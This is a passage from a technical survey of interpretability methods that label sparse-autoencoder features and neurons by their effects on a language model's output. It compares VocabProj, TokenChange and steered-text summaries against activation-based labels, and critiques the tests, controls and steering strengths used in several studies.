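Like VocabProj, TokenChange uses both ends of the ranking without distinguishing them. Suppose amplifying a feature makes "hot", "warm" and "boiling" more likely and "cold", "icy" and "frozen" less likely. An explainer given all six words without the direction of each change could reasonably answer "temperature". That label would be accurate, but someone who wanted the model to write about cold weather couldn't tell from it whether to amplify or suppress the feature.

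Listing increases and decreases separately would require no extra computation, because the calculation already gives the sign of each change. The label's wording can also help. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) instructs its explainer to write a label of the form "say X" when a feature consistently promotes a particular next token or category. Because output tokens can be noisy, it also instructs the explainer to use them only when they form a clear pattern. An instruction like that might have kept the markup elements out of the label for the "election year" feature.

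### When the average hides the effect

Better prompts and separate lists don't help if a feature pushes the same token in opposite directions on different texts. Take the earlier example of a feature that copies the last name mentioned. One prompt ends with Anna and the other with Omar, and amplifying the feature changes the logits as follows:

| Token | Change in Anna's prompt | Change in Omar's prompt | Average |
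|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | +4 | −4 | 0 |
| Omar | −4 | +4 | 0 |
| said | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

A change of 4 multiplies or divides a token's odds by about 55, but the average change for each name is still zero, and "said" tops the list. An explainer might conclude that the feature is about reported speech.

Averaging can also hide an effect that doesn't cancel out. If a token rises by 4 at one of the 1,024 positions and doesn't change elsewhere, its average change is 0.004. Averaging the absolute changes would bring both names in the table to the top, but it would discard the direction of the effect. A separate list for each prompt would preserve the direction, but the explainer would have to reconcile 32 lists.

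Hoang and colleagues tested how consistent such effects are with a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. They took SAE features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and removed each one in up to 64 contexts where it was active. They compared the resulting logits with those from the full SAE reconstruction, so that they would not mistake reconstruction error for the feature's effect. They then scaled each set of logit changes to the same length, and counted a feature as having one consistent direction if the average cosine similarity between contexts was at least 0.8. One group contained features tied to fixed facts, selected for their role in recalling a city's country. Of the 10,632 features in this group with enough data, 25 had one consistent direction. Another 14–36%, depending on the type of SAE, had effects with some simpler structure, usually spanning several directions. The other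 group contained 239 features that were active throughout tasks such as copying a word from the prompt or applying a made-up rule. Three of these had one consistent direction, and three had effects confined to a few directions.

A single averaged label may therefore poorly describe a feature that copies or applies rules, since the token it should promote depends on the prompt. Averaging may distort the labels of features tied to facts less. Exact reversals like the one in the table were rare (14 of 10,632), and 0.8 is a strict cutoff. Even with an average similarity of 0.5, the average of the scaled changes would keep about 70% of its full length, which could be enough to bring the shared tokens to the top of the list. Hoang and colleagues also removed features at their natural strength, while TokenChange amplifies them. A very strong clamp pushes the logits toward the same values on every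 prompt, so a heavily amplified feature can produce a consistent list of tokens even if its effects vary widely when the model uses it normally.

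## The 2025 comparison of input-based and output-based descriptions

Output-based labels are useful only if they describe a feature's effect better than MaxAct labels do. The main evidence on this is an experiment that Gur-Arieh and colleagues presented in July 2025 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They labeled about 12,000 features and tested each label in two ways. The input test checks whether the label predicts what activates the feature, and the output test checks whether it predicts what the model writes when someone amplifies the feature.

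### The input test

The comparison of projection matrices described earlier used this same test. Gemini 1.5 Pro reads a label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones that should not. Its instructions are to interpret the label literally, to use the label's own words in the activating sentences, and to make the neutral sentences completely unrelated. The researchers run all ten sentences through the model and record the feature's highest activation in each. The label passes if

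m̄_activating > m̄_neutral

where each m̄ is the average over five sentences.

A label can pass this test on little evidence. If the activating sentences have maximum activations of 0, 0, 6, 0 and 0, and the neutral ones are all at 0, the averages are 1.2 and 0, and the label passes because of one token in one sentence. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that a pass-or-fail threshold may oversimplify how a feature behaves. The test also does little to catch labels that are too broad, because the neutral sentences are unrelated to the label. For example, the label "the word stop" would probably pass for EleutherAI's feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The agent that Liu and colleagues built in 2026 tests for such labels by adding near misses, prompts close in meaning to the label but outside its stated scope.

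A wrong label is also much more likely to pass for a neuron than for an SAE feature. An SAE feature is inactive on most text, so with a wrong label, both groups usually average zero, and a tie counts as a failure. A neuron nearly always has some activation, so one average will be higher than the other, and a wrong label should pass about half the time. Input scores for neurons and SAE features are therefore not comparable.

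*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) used a stricter version for neurons, with 40 sentences in each group and a one-sided t-test at the 5% level. Its random baseline still passed 17–25% of the time. This is probably because sentences written for one label share a topic, and many neurons respond slightly more to some topics than to others, even when the label is wrong.

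### The output test

For the output test, the model continues three open-ended prompts ("I think", "We" and "The explanation is simple:") with the feature clamped at every token. It writes up to 25 tokens for each prompt at each of four clamp values, which makes 12 short texts. The researchers produce two more sets of 12 the same way, each by clamping a different random feature. A judge, GPT-4o mini, reads the label and the three sets and must pick the set that came from the labeled feature. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

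As mentioned earlier, the researchers choose clamp values that change the model's next-token probabilities by a set amount. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_t P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)]

Here P(t) is the probability of token t with the clamp, Q(t) is its probability without the clamp, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose "war" normally has a probability of 10%, and the clamp raises it and scales down every other token's probability by the same factor. A rise to about 36% gives a KL divergence of 0.25, and a rise to about 50% gives 0.5.

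The researchers choose one positive and one negative clamp value for each of the experiment's two divergence targets. They measure the divergence at only the first token after each of the three prompts and average the results. In a check on 800 features from Gemma-2-2B, targets of 0.5 and 1 gave similar scores.

One label in the experiment was "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions". With positive clamps, the model wrote about a contagious new epidemic, an opioid crisis and a migration crisis "of biblical proportions". It also produced complaints about flies in restaurants and an "invasion of worms in my barn". With negative clamps, its topics had no obvious theme and included films from the 1990s and user expectations for a website. If this feature is typical, most of the judge's information comes from the positively clamped half of the texts.

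### Models, features and labels

Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled features at random from every layer of four models:

| Model | Source of the features | Features per layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope SAEs, about 16,000 and 65,000 features wide | 40 from each SAE | 4,160 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope SAEs, about 32,000 wide | 40 from each SAE | 2,560 |
| GPT-2 small | OpenAI's SAEs, about 32,000 and 128,000 wide | 40 from each SAE | 2,880 |
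| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | MLP neurons | 80 | 2,560 |

Each group of SAEs includes some trained on the residual stream and some on MLP layers. The GPT-2 results below cover only the narrower SAEs.

For SAE features, the MaxAct labels came from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts labels and activation data. To check the quality of these labels, the researchers wrote their own MaxAct labels for 1,080 features from the same data. Of the new labels, 48% passed the input test, compared with 46% of Neuronpedia's. For the neurons, the researchers wrote MaxAct labels using activation data from the research group Transluce. They also tested Transluce's own labels, which they call MaxAct++. Transluce writes several candidate labels for each neuron and keeps the one with the best simulation score.

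The experiment also includes combinations of methods, called ensembles. In a raw ensemble, the explainer writes one label from the combined evidence of two or three methods, such as five activating sentences and a list of projected tokens. In a concatenated ensemble, each of the three methods produces its own label, and the researchers join the labels. They also tried having a language model summarize the three labels, but this did worse throughout.

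### What the labels predict about activation

This table gives the percentage of labels that passed the input test, averaged over layers. The 95% margins of error range from 1.2 to 2.9 percentage points.

| Method | Gemma-2 residual | Gemma-2 MLP | Llama-3.1 residual | Llama-3.1 MLP | Llama-3.1 Instruct neurons | GPT-2 residual | GPT-2 MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.6 | 50.4 | 30.3 | 56.4 | 85.6 | 44.4 | 39.7 |
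| MaxAct++ | – | – | – | – | 89.8 | – | – |
| VocabProj | 50.1 | 20.9 | 18.2 | 20.2 | 71.2 | 23.7 | 6.3 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 | 22.3 | 21.4 | 25.4 | 74.0 | 25.4 | 6.1 |
| Raw: MaxAct + VocabProj | 66.9 | 56.6 | 36.9 | 62.1 | 86.7 | 59.6 | 51.2 |
| Raw: MaxAct + TokenChange | 67.0 | 56.4 | 37.2 | 65.8 | 87.2 | 58.8 | 51.1 |
| Raw: VocabProj + TokenChange | 53.1 | 24.3 | 20.9 | 22.6 | 72.4 | 29.2 | 7.1 |
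| Raw: all three | 66.6 | 55.7 | 36.0 | 62.7 | 86.2 | 60.4 | 50.2 |
| Concatenated: all three | 57.7 | 31.6 | 28.5 | 39.1 | 84.9 | 42.4 | 24.4 |

MaxAct beats VocabProj and TokenChange in every column, as expected, since it summarizes activating text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that the output-based methods can often serve as substitutes that need less compute even here, citing the 3.5-point gap between MaxAct and the raw combination of VocabProj and TokenChange on Gemma-2 residual features. In the other six columns, however, that gap ranges from 9 to 34 points.

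Gemma-2 uses the same matrix for input and output tokens, which may help VocabProj on the residual features. The shared matrix can't be enough by itself, though, since VocabProj passes only 20.9% of the time on the same model's MLP features.

More surprisingly, information about a feature's output helps to predict its input. Every raw ensemble that includes MaxAct beats plain MaxAct in every column, by as much as 16 points on GPT-2 residual features. The researchers suggest that a longer and more informative label gives the sentence writer more chances to include at least one activating token. If so, some of the gain comes from the test being lenient, because a label that names four possible triggers can pass when only one is correct.

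Concatenation has the opposite effect. On Gemma-2 MLP features, the concatenated label passes 31.6% of the time, compared with 50.4% for MaxAct alone, even though it contains the whole MaxAct label. This may be because the sentence writer is told that it doesn't have to cover every group in the label. It could therefore write all five sentences about the output-based parts, which usually fail to activate these features.

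### What the labels predict about steered text

This table gives the percentage of labels for which the judge picked the correct set of steered text. Random guessing would be correct 33.3% of the time, and the margins of error are 1.9 to 2.9 percentage points.

| Method | Gemma-2 residual | Gemma-2 MLP | Llama-3.1 residual | Llama-3.1 MLP | Llama-3.1 Instruct neurons | GPT-2 residual | GPT-2 MLP |
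|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 49.2 | 35.1 | 71.8 | 49.6 | 36.9 | 44.1 | 34.0 |
| MaxAct++ | – | – | – | – | 39.0 | – | – |
| VocabProj | 56.5 | 37.2 | 64.2 | 48.2 | 45.8 | 42.8 | 38.3 |
| TokenChange | 54.9 | 40.3 | 72.0 | 53.1 | 43.8 | 43.4 | 36.5 |
| Raw: MaxAct + VocabProj | 52.0 | 38.6 | 68.9 | 45.8 | 40.7 | 47.2 | 38.1 |
| Raw: MaxAct + TokenChange | 61.9 | 46.2 | 68.0 | 48.9 | 41.7 | 47.2 | 40.3 |
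| Raw: VocabProj + TokenChange | 63.0 | 46.6 | 67.4 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 44.2 | 40.9 |
| Raw: all three | 64.9 | 48.7 | 71.2 | 51.6 | 41.8 | 47.2 | 37.1 |
| Concatenated: all three | 66.9 | 49.9 | 75.4 | 55.5 | 44.6 | 46.9 | 37.2 |

The raw scores understate the differences because they include lucky guesses. If the judge recognizes the right set for a share k of the features and guesses at random for the rest, the score is k + (1 − k)/3. On Gemma-2 residual features, MaxAct's score of 49.2% corresponds to a k of 24%, and VocabProj's 56.5% to a k of 35%. On Gemma-2 MLP features, k is 3% for MaxAct and 10% for TokenChange. MaxAct labels for those features, and for GPT-2's MLP features, are therefore almost useless for predicting what steering will do.

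VocabProj beats MaxAct on this test in only four of the seven columns and TokenChange in six, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues write that the output-based methods beat MaxAct for all models and feature types. On Llama-3.1 residual features, MaxAct leads VocabProj by 7.6 points, more than the margins of error can explain. It also leads by 1.4 points on Llama-3.1 MLP features and 1.3 points on GPT-2 residual features, differences small enough to be noise. TokenChange beats MaxAct by only 0.2 points on Llama-3.1 residual features.

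Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe leads of up to 15–30%, but leads that large occur only on the input test, where they favor MaxAct. On the output test, the largest lead of an output-based method over MaxAct is 8.9 points, for VocabProj on Llama-3.1 Instruct neurons. Even MaxAct++, which uses Transluce's method of choosing the label that best predicts activations, scores only 39.0% on those neurons, so choosing labels this way evidently adds little information about effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite a finding by Paulo and colleagues that several input-based scores correlated negatively with a score based on intervening on the feature.

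MaxAct's success on Llama-3.1 residual features is harder to explain. The judge matches 71.8% of its labels to the right steered text, but only 30.3% of them pass the input test. These features may activate on a narrower range of inputs than their labels suggest. If so, five short sentences would seldom activate them, but clamping would still turn them on and produce text roughly on the label's topic.

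In Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 and GPT-2, residual stream features score higher than MLP features. The researchers suggest that MLP layers change the residual stream gradually, which might make their features harder to steer. But the clamp values already compensate for a weak effect, since every feature has to reach the same KL divergence. A better explanation may be that MLP features spread their effect over many unrelated tokens, or that the strong clamps they need push the model toward incoherent text. Either would make it harder for the judge to recognize a theme.

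### Which combination works best

Combining methods helps most on Gemma-2, where the concatenated label beats the best single method on the output test by about 10 points for both residual and MLP features. On the other models, the benefit is small or absent. The concatenated label has the highest output score in four of the seven columns, but it does slightly worse than VocabProj alone on the Llama-3.1 Instruct neurons and GPT-2's MLP features.

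Adding activating text to projected tokens can make the label worse at predicting output. On Gemma-2 residual features, VocabProj's score drops from 56.5% to 52.0% when the explainer is also given MaxAct's evidence, and scores drop similarly on Llama-3.1 Instruct neurons. For these ensembles, the explainer is instructed to describe in one or two sentences what triggers the feature and what the feature then does, so part of the label describes text that the judge is not given.

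Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that format explains why raw ensembles do better on the input test and concatenated labels do better on the output test. They suggest that long labels help the sentence writer, while concise ones are easier to match to steered text. This doesn't fit the two formats well, because a concatenated label contains three complete labels and should usually be longer than the one or two sentences of a raw ensemble. Concatenated labels may do better on the output test because they keep all the promoted words that an explainer would drop from a short summary. The researchers also found that the ensembles were sensitive to the wording of the prompt, so a better prompt might change which format does better.

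The raw ensemble of all three methods is a reasonable choice for someone who wants one label for both purposes. On Gemma-2 residual features, it is within half a point of the best input score and within two points of the best output score. On Llama-3.1 residual features, it is 1.2 points below the best input score and 4.2 points below the best output score.

Avrahamy and colleagues (2026) made a related comparison using the stricter input test. For each neuron, they found the SAE features that lined up best with its weights and tested whether the concepts in those features' labels activated the neuron. Labels based on activating text alone passed 33–45% of the time, depending on the model and layer. Labels that also drew on the top 50 projected tokens passed 34–49% of the time, an improvement of 1 to 5 points in each layer. The two sets of labels came from different prompts, so the extra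 tokens may not account for the whole improvement.

For neurons, the larger problem may be that one label has to cover several unrelated meanings. Avrahamy and colleagues split each neuron's weights into directions that project onto small sets of related tokens, label each direction, and merge the labels. In head-to-head comparisons, the merged labels won two to three times as often as labels based on both activating text and projected tokens.

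### Four relations between the labels

To learn how input-based and output-based labels for the same feature differ, which the scores don't measure, Gur-Arieh and colleagues read the MaxAct and VocabProj labels for 100 features from the narrower Gemma Scope SAEs and sorted the pairs by hand. Half the features came from the residual stream and half from MLP layers.

| Relation | Share | MaxAct label of an example feature | VocabProj label of the same feature |
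|---|---|---|---|
| Similar: the labels match | 41% | Genres of storytelling, especially horror, drama and fantasy | Genres of storytelling, especially horror, drama and suspense |
| Composition: each label covers a different aspect, and together they make sense | 23% | Political events and milestones | Days, weeks, weekends and months |
| Abstraction: the output concept is broader than the input concept | 23% | Bird species and wildlife activities | Birdwatching and ornithology |
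| Different: the labels have no clear relation | 13% | Notable locations, organizations or events | Self-reflection, purpose and generalization |

The composition example is the "election year" feature discussed earlier. Neither of its labels would allow someone to guess the other.

The line between the categories is not always clear. The researchers use the bird feature as their example of abstraction, but birdwatching is arguably a narrower subject than bird species and wildlife. The mismatch in the "different" pair may also be partly an error in one label. TokenChange's label for the same feature includes variations of the word "general", along with insight and observation. Perhaps the feature promotes "general" and related tokens, and VocabProj's explainer turned them into a theme of philosophical reflection.

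With 100 features, the true share behind the 13% figure could easily be from 8% to 21%. The sort also covers only descriptions that passed both the input test and the output test. That removes many pairs in which one description was wrong, so the share of similar pairs is probably lower among all features.

### Checks with human annotators

To check whether GPT-4o mini was a competent judge, Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared it with three graduate students, who took the output test for 100 features, half from Gemma-2-2B and half from Llama-3.1-8B. They used the alternative annotator test, which leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining people about as well as the person left out does. The test gives the model a small allowance, here 0.15, because it is cheaper than a human. GPT-4o mini passed against all three students (p = 0.03), and the researchers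 report that it did better at the task than the students did.

This supports using the model in place of people. However, the students saw only VocabProj labels, so their answers can't show whether the judge is biased for or against MaxAct labels.

In a second evaluation, six graduate students rated the MaxAct, VocabProj and raw-ensemble labels of 100 random SAE features from Gemma-2-2B on how well each label described the feature's triggers and its effects. As in the automatic tests, MaxAct scored higher than VocabProj on triggers and lower on effects, and the ensemble scored highest on both.

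The students rated VocabProj somewhat lower on effects than the researchers had expected from the automatic scores. The researchers suggest that people have trouble noticing subtle changes spread over many short texts. They also warn that MaxAct may have had an unfair advantage on triggers, because its labels came from the same activating examples that the students used to judge them. The agreement between the students' ratings and the automatic tests covers only Gemma-2-2B, where VocabProj already beats MaxAct on the output test. Repeating the study on Llama-3.1 residual features would be more informative, since the automatic ranking there is the reverse.

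### Does the output test favor output-based labels?

TokenChange and the output test both clamp a feature at every token, which makes certain words more likely. TokenChange lists those words, while the output test has the model write text with the feature clamped. The researchers instruct the judge to look for the label's "literal words" as well as its themes, so a label that repeats the promoted words should score better than one that expresses the same idea differently. For example, the text about worms in a barn has nothing to do with urgent global issues, but it contains the word "invasion", which was in the label.

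Some of this advantage is legitimate, because an output-based label is meant to predict what steering will produce. MaxAct has a similar advantage on the input test. The bias also can't be overwhelming, since MaxAct beat VocabProj on Llama-3.1 residual features.

The resemblance matters more if someone uses the output score to measure what a feature does in ordinary use. Openings such as "I think", like TokenChange's random prompts, would usually leave the feature inactive. The label "words about war" could therefore pass the test for the feature that brings war into business text. A feature that copies names might produce no recognizable theme after any of the three prompts, in which case even a perfect label would fail about two-thirds of the time.

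Two other properties of the test make it lenient toward every method. First, the competing texts come from random features and are usually about unrelated topics, so a label could be much too broad and still pass, as long as it is closer to the right topic than to the two others. Second, half the texts come from negative clamps, which promote the tokens that the feature normally suppresses. A label that named only the suppressed concept could match these texts and pass, even though it would mislead anyone who amplified the feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the output test as fairly noisy and tried to compensate with large samples and several prompts, but larger samples would not correct either problem.

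Liu and colleagues amplified a feature in text that activates it and recorded how much each token's logit changed. A judge decided which of these tokens fit the feature's label. The test involved no generated text or competing features. The token-coverage score is the share of the total logit increase that the label covers, minus a penalty for tokens that the label wrongly describes as promoted. On 100 features of Gemma-2-2B, TokenChange labels scored 27.8%. The penalty may account for some of the low score, because TokenChange mixes raised and lowered tokens. TokenChange also uses random prompts, while this test used activating text, and that difference may account for some of the rest.

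## Summarizing text generated with a feature amplified

VocabProj and TokenChange both give the explainer a list of tokens. A third method gives it passages that the model wrote with the feature amplified, alongside passages that the model wrote normally, and the explainer writes a label based on what changed. The 2025 comparison also had models write steered text, but only to test labels drawn from other evidence.

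### The procedure

Published versions differ in detail but share these steps:

1. Choose prompts that the model could continue in many ways.
2. Have the model continue each prompt normally, which corresponds to a steering strength of zero.
3. Have it continue the same prompts with the feature's direction added at every token, at several positive and negative strengths.
4. Show the explainer both sets of texts and ask what the steering changed.

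The explainer is a separate model that runs without the feature amplified, so its only evidence about the feature is the text it is given. That text has to include unsteered replies because the steered model's usual behavior can be mistaken for an effect of the feature. For example, when Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT plays a character, it often opens its reply with a stage direction in parentheses. An explainer given only steered replies might report that the feature produces stage directions.

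### What passages show that token lists miss

Suppose a feature makes a model write longer sentences. At most token positions, it might slightly lower the logit of the period and raise the logits of the comma, "and" and "which". Even if TokenChange listed all of these tokens, the explainer might describe them as "punctuation and function words". The longer sentences would be obvious in a few paragraphs generated with the feature amplified.

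Generated text can also show a feature's effect on layout. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, amplified a Llama-3.1-8B feature whose label was about lists and list-making. The model's continuation of "Photosynthesis is characterized by" changed from an ordinary description to a labeled list. A token list might have shown only the word "list", which appeared twice in the new continuation, and not the change in layout.

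Small effects can also build up as the model writes, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next one. TokenChange prevents this by using fixed prompts.

Some features act mainly on later tokens. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, removed SAE features from layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B at the token where each was most active. They then measured the change in the model's predictions as a KL divergence and calculated

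Q = (sum of the KL divergences at later positions) / (KL divergence for the next token)

A feature with a high Q has most of its effect later, when attention at other positions reads its output. Rofin and colleagues amplified features and had the model generate 64 samples of 20 tokens for each. Amplifying features with a high Q produced more computer code and punctuation than average.

They measured this by counting punctuation marks and having a language model identify the code. Counting is less likely than an explainer's summary to introduce invented themes, but it can find only the properties a researcher chose to count.

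### Features that help detect AI-written text

In *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) studied how AI-written text differs from human writing. They ran both kinds of text through Gemma-2-2B and looked for SAE features whose activations helped a classifier tell the two kinds apart, focusing on layer 16. To see what these features did, they steered the model with each one at 14 strengths, from −4 to 4 times the feature's highest activation on a reference dataset.

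The published examples use three prompts. Two are the openings of factual sentences, "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and "The Atlantic Ocean separates the continents of". The third is a short account by someone whose eyes see colors slightly differently. The explainer, GPT-4o, received sequences of 50 generations that paired original texts with versions in which the feature was stronger or weaker. It had to suggest a function for each feature, classify its effect as semantic, stylistic or structural, and describe the changes it observed.

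Kuznetsov and colleagues also read each feature's activating texts by hand. They present the results in three columns, headed "Manual", "ChatGPT" and "Steering":

| Feature | Manual | ChatGPT | Steering, at strengths of 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3608 | Ill-formed characters and words that would be normal in scientific text, such as numbers and brackets | Sentence complexity and readability | Overly complex sentences with many clauses |
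| 6587 | Numbered lists and other step-by-step text | Directness or explanatory buildup | Long-winded introductions |
| 12390 | Linking words in discussions of research | Sentence complexity and variety of syntax | Overly complex sentences with many clauses |
| 6513 | Informal, opinionated speech | Density of facts or elaboration | Unnecessary historical or background detail |
| 14953 | Second-person recommendations, such as "You should" | Formality and academic tone | Highly academic or dense phrasing |

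The last two columns correspond to the function and the observed changes that GPT-4o had to report, so they are probably two parts of one interpretation. If so, their agreement is not independent evidence for that interpretation.

For feature 3608, the manual and steering interpretations have almost nothing in common. The Neuronpedia label, "tokens associated with mathematical expressions", is close to the manual interpretation, and Kuznetsov and colleagues consider the label too narrow. Both interpretations could be right, since a feature might fire on fragments of formulas and also push the model toward the dense sentences of scientific prose. A researcher could check for the effect on prose by measuring sentence length at each steering strength.

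GPT-4o described features 3608 and 12390 in nearly the same words, although the features activate on different text. They may have the same effect, or GPT-4o's descriptions may have been too general to distinguish them.

The published samples contradict some of the labels. According to its label, feature 6513 should produce brief facts without context at negative strengths and unnecessary background at positive ones. But at −4, the model added that Neil Armstrong had been a Navy pilot, a test pilot and an engineer. At 4, it called him "a great American hero" and added "What a cool guy!" The manual interpretation, informal and opinionated speech, fits these samples much better. With feature 14953 at 4, the model described the first person on the Moon as "an international organization that you should contact". Kuznetsov and colleagues acknowledge that this feature turns every response into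 legal advice, an effect that GPT-4o's label of formality doesn't capture.

In both cases, the steered text contained good evidence, but the explainer misinterpreted it. The task's wording may have contributed, since GPT-4o had to look for each feature's "hidden meaning" and had no explicit option to report that nothing had changed.

### Features of the assistant and its characters

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, used a more systematic version to study how Gemma-3-4B-IT represents who is speaking. In their dataset, the model replied as its usual assistant, played one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), or wrote a story. They collected the SAE features active on the words "you" and "I" and at the boundary between the user's message and the reply. They kept features that were active often enough and whose activity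 varied between settings. Features from the boundary also had to stay active when they reworded the instructions.

They then steered each feature on 12 separate prompts, four for each setting. They added the feature's direction at 2 and −2 times its peak activation and generated three texts per prompt at each strength. They divided the resulting 72 texts into six groups of 12 by setting and sign, and gave them, along with 36 unsteered texts, to the explainer, Qwen-3.7 Max. It described the most coherent effect of positive steering and of negative steering, and listed the texts that showed each effect. They kept a feature if the explainer listed at least 10 of the 12 texts in at least two groups.

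The whole process reduced 11,755 features to 108 at layer 9, 31,357 to 225 at layer 17, and 26,364 to 196 at layer 22. The researchers then inspected the explainer's output and sorted the remaining features into classes. They placed a feature in one of the four main classes (the first four in the table) only if it clearly showed the characteristic effect in at least four of the six groups. Only three groups have positive steering, so a feature could not qualify through amplification alone.

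The researchers also ran the same steering test on 50 random directions per layer, scaled to match the features' peak activations. Thirty-six passed at layer 9, 30 at layer 17 and 20 at layer 22. The table gives each class's share of the features and random directions that passed.

| Class | Effect on the text | Features, layers 9 / 17 / 22 | Random directions, layers 9 / 17 / 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
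| Narrative | More vivid, with more literary devices | 25% / 16% / 15% | 0% / 3% / 0% |
| Tone | A different register, such as formal, childlike or gritty | 5% / 21% / 18% | 8% / 10% / 5% |
| Concept | A recurring subject, such as animals, teaching or heavy machinery | 2% / 11% / 21% | 3% / 0% / 5% |
| Assistant-inducing | Assistant-like behavior, comments on the task, or characters who admit to being an AI | 7% / 2% / 1% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
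| Structural | Changes in paragraphs, punctuation or grammar | 32% / 23% / 26% | 19% / 10% / 5% |
| Emotional | Emotional content, probably left over from the dataset | 4% / 3% / 1% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Indistinct | Weak effects, or different effects in different groups | 26% / 26% / 21% | 69% / 77% / 85% |

Several of these effects would be hard to recognize from a token list. With one tone feature amplified, the model introduced itself as "a really big helper, like a super smart robot". Amplifying feature 17452 in layer 9, an assistant-inducing feature, makes the model describe how someone should write a story or play a character instead of doing it. In the dataset, this feature fired on every request for a story and never in the other two settings. An input-based label would probably be "requests for a story", and a reader couldn't tell from that label that amplifying the feature can stop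 the model from writing one.

### Effects that any direction could have

Passing the steering test is weak evidence that a feature has a distinctive function, since 40–72% of the random directions passed too. A large enough push in almost any direction changes the text, and a capable explainer can usually describe the change. Danilov and colleagues' random directions produced tones such as "melancholic" and "grounded" and concepts such as "burdens".

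The classes are more informative than the pass rate. If random directions were narrative as often as the layer 9 features, about 9 of the 36 that passed would have been narrative, but none were. The evidence for assistant-inducing features is weaker because they are rare. If random directions were assistant-inducing at the same rates as the features, only three or four of the 86 that passed would have been in this class, so finding none could be luck, though that is unlikely. The comparison would be more convincing if the people assigning classes did not know which directions were random.

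A random direction of the same length as a feature's direction may not be a fair comparison, because it can have a smaller effect on the model. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) suppressed three SAE features of Qwen3-1.7B together and compared this with random directions that distorted the residual stream by the same amount. A detector found placeholder text in 7 of 72 completions with the features suppressed and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions. The random directions still reduced the variety of words by about a third.

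A stricter control would amplify the feature and the random directions by amounts that change the model's predictions equally, as measured by KL divergence. If a label then fit the feature's texts but not the random directions' texts, it would be unlikely to describe only a general effect of disturbing the model.

### Choosing the strength

If steering is too weak, the generated text doesn't change, or it changes in a misleading way. Ronge and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-8B with "My favorite sport is" and amplified a feature for tennis. At a strength of 1, the model's answer changed from baseball to soccer, and it became tennis only at a strength of 2. An explainer given only the first result might have labeled the feature "soccer" or "team sports".

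A feature for coffee's effects on health worked as expected at an amplification strength of 5. At 6, the favorite drink in the model's output became hot tea, with coffee mentioned only later, and at 8 the grammar began to break down. Other features had no visible effect below 10. Ronge and colleagues found that the layer also matters, since steering tended to cause chaotic text in early layers and to have little influence in late ones. Danilov and colleagues left out layer 29 of Gemma-3-4B-IT's 34 layers because steering so late has little influence.

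The effect can also change in kind at strengths between too weak and too strong. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a Qwen feature whose activating text suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", for statements such as "as an AI, I don't have feelings". On questions about the model's identity, 87.5% of the unsteered replies contained a disclaimer. When the researchers added the feature's direction at a strength of 500, the model adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead. At 1,000, the disclaimers were gone. Only a minority of the philosophical replies were fully coherent. A feature in Gemma-2-2B-it gave a clearer example, because the text remained coherent when steering at a strength of −200 replaced disclaimers with a collective "we".

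It is unclear how common such switches are. The researchers screened the 50 Qwen features most associated with this kind of introspective text and found no other coherent cases, but amplification strong enough to change the style had usually already damaged the text.

One remedy is to show the explainer a range of strengths, as Kuznetsov and colleagues did. Both their team and Danilov's set the strengths as multiples of peak activation. Another remedy is to choose the strength that produces a target KL divergence, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did when they tested labels. However, a target measured only at the first generated token doesn't guarantee that the rest of the passage will be coherent.

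The passages therefore need a separate check for breakdown, and the usual detectors of loops and abnormal lengths are not enough. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found settings in which these detectors flagged no text even though the variety of words had fallen to a third of its normal level. An explainer given such passages could easily describe the damage as a style, such as "simple, repetitive language".

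### The influence of the prompt

The choice of prompt limits what amplifying a feature can reveal about it. Ronge and colleagues tested a feature labeled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" with the prompt "An example for a bird is". The model's output was "hummingbird" without steering and "American Robin" at steering strengths of 2, 5 and 10. Because any sensible completion names a bird, this result reveals little about whether the feature represents robins, common birds or something broader.

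The setting can also hide an effect. Danilov and colleagues found features that made the assistant and its characters offer help or comfort the user, but most of these had no such effect on the characters in stories, so a researcher who used only story prompts would have missed most of them.

When the prompts are varied, the explainer may invent a separate explanation for each group. This happened while Danilov and colleagues were developing their method, so they instructed the explainer to look for one effect across all six groups and allowed it to report no clear effect. But a feature with different effects in different settings may then be classed as indistinct, even if each effect is real.

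### Testing a label on new text

An explainer can also base its label on a theme that appears in the steered texts by chance. Suppose it can detect any of 200 themes, and each has a 2% chance of appearing much more often in those texts by luck. On average, four themes will do so, and one is enough for a plausible label. If a judge scores the label on the same texts, the label will score well because the explainer wrote it to fit them. On texts from new prompts, the theme would again have only a 2% chance of standing out.

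Danilov and colleagues require an effect to appear in 10 of 12 texts, but this test is circular because the explainer identifies the effect and counts it in the same texts. The 12 texts in each group are also weaker evidence than texts from 12 different prompts would be, because they come from only four prompts. Three samples from one prompt can show that an effect is not a fluke of sampling, but not that it extends to other prompts.

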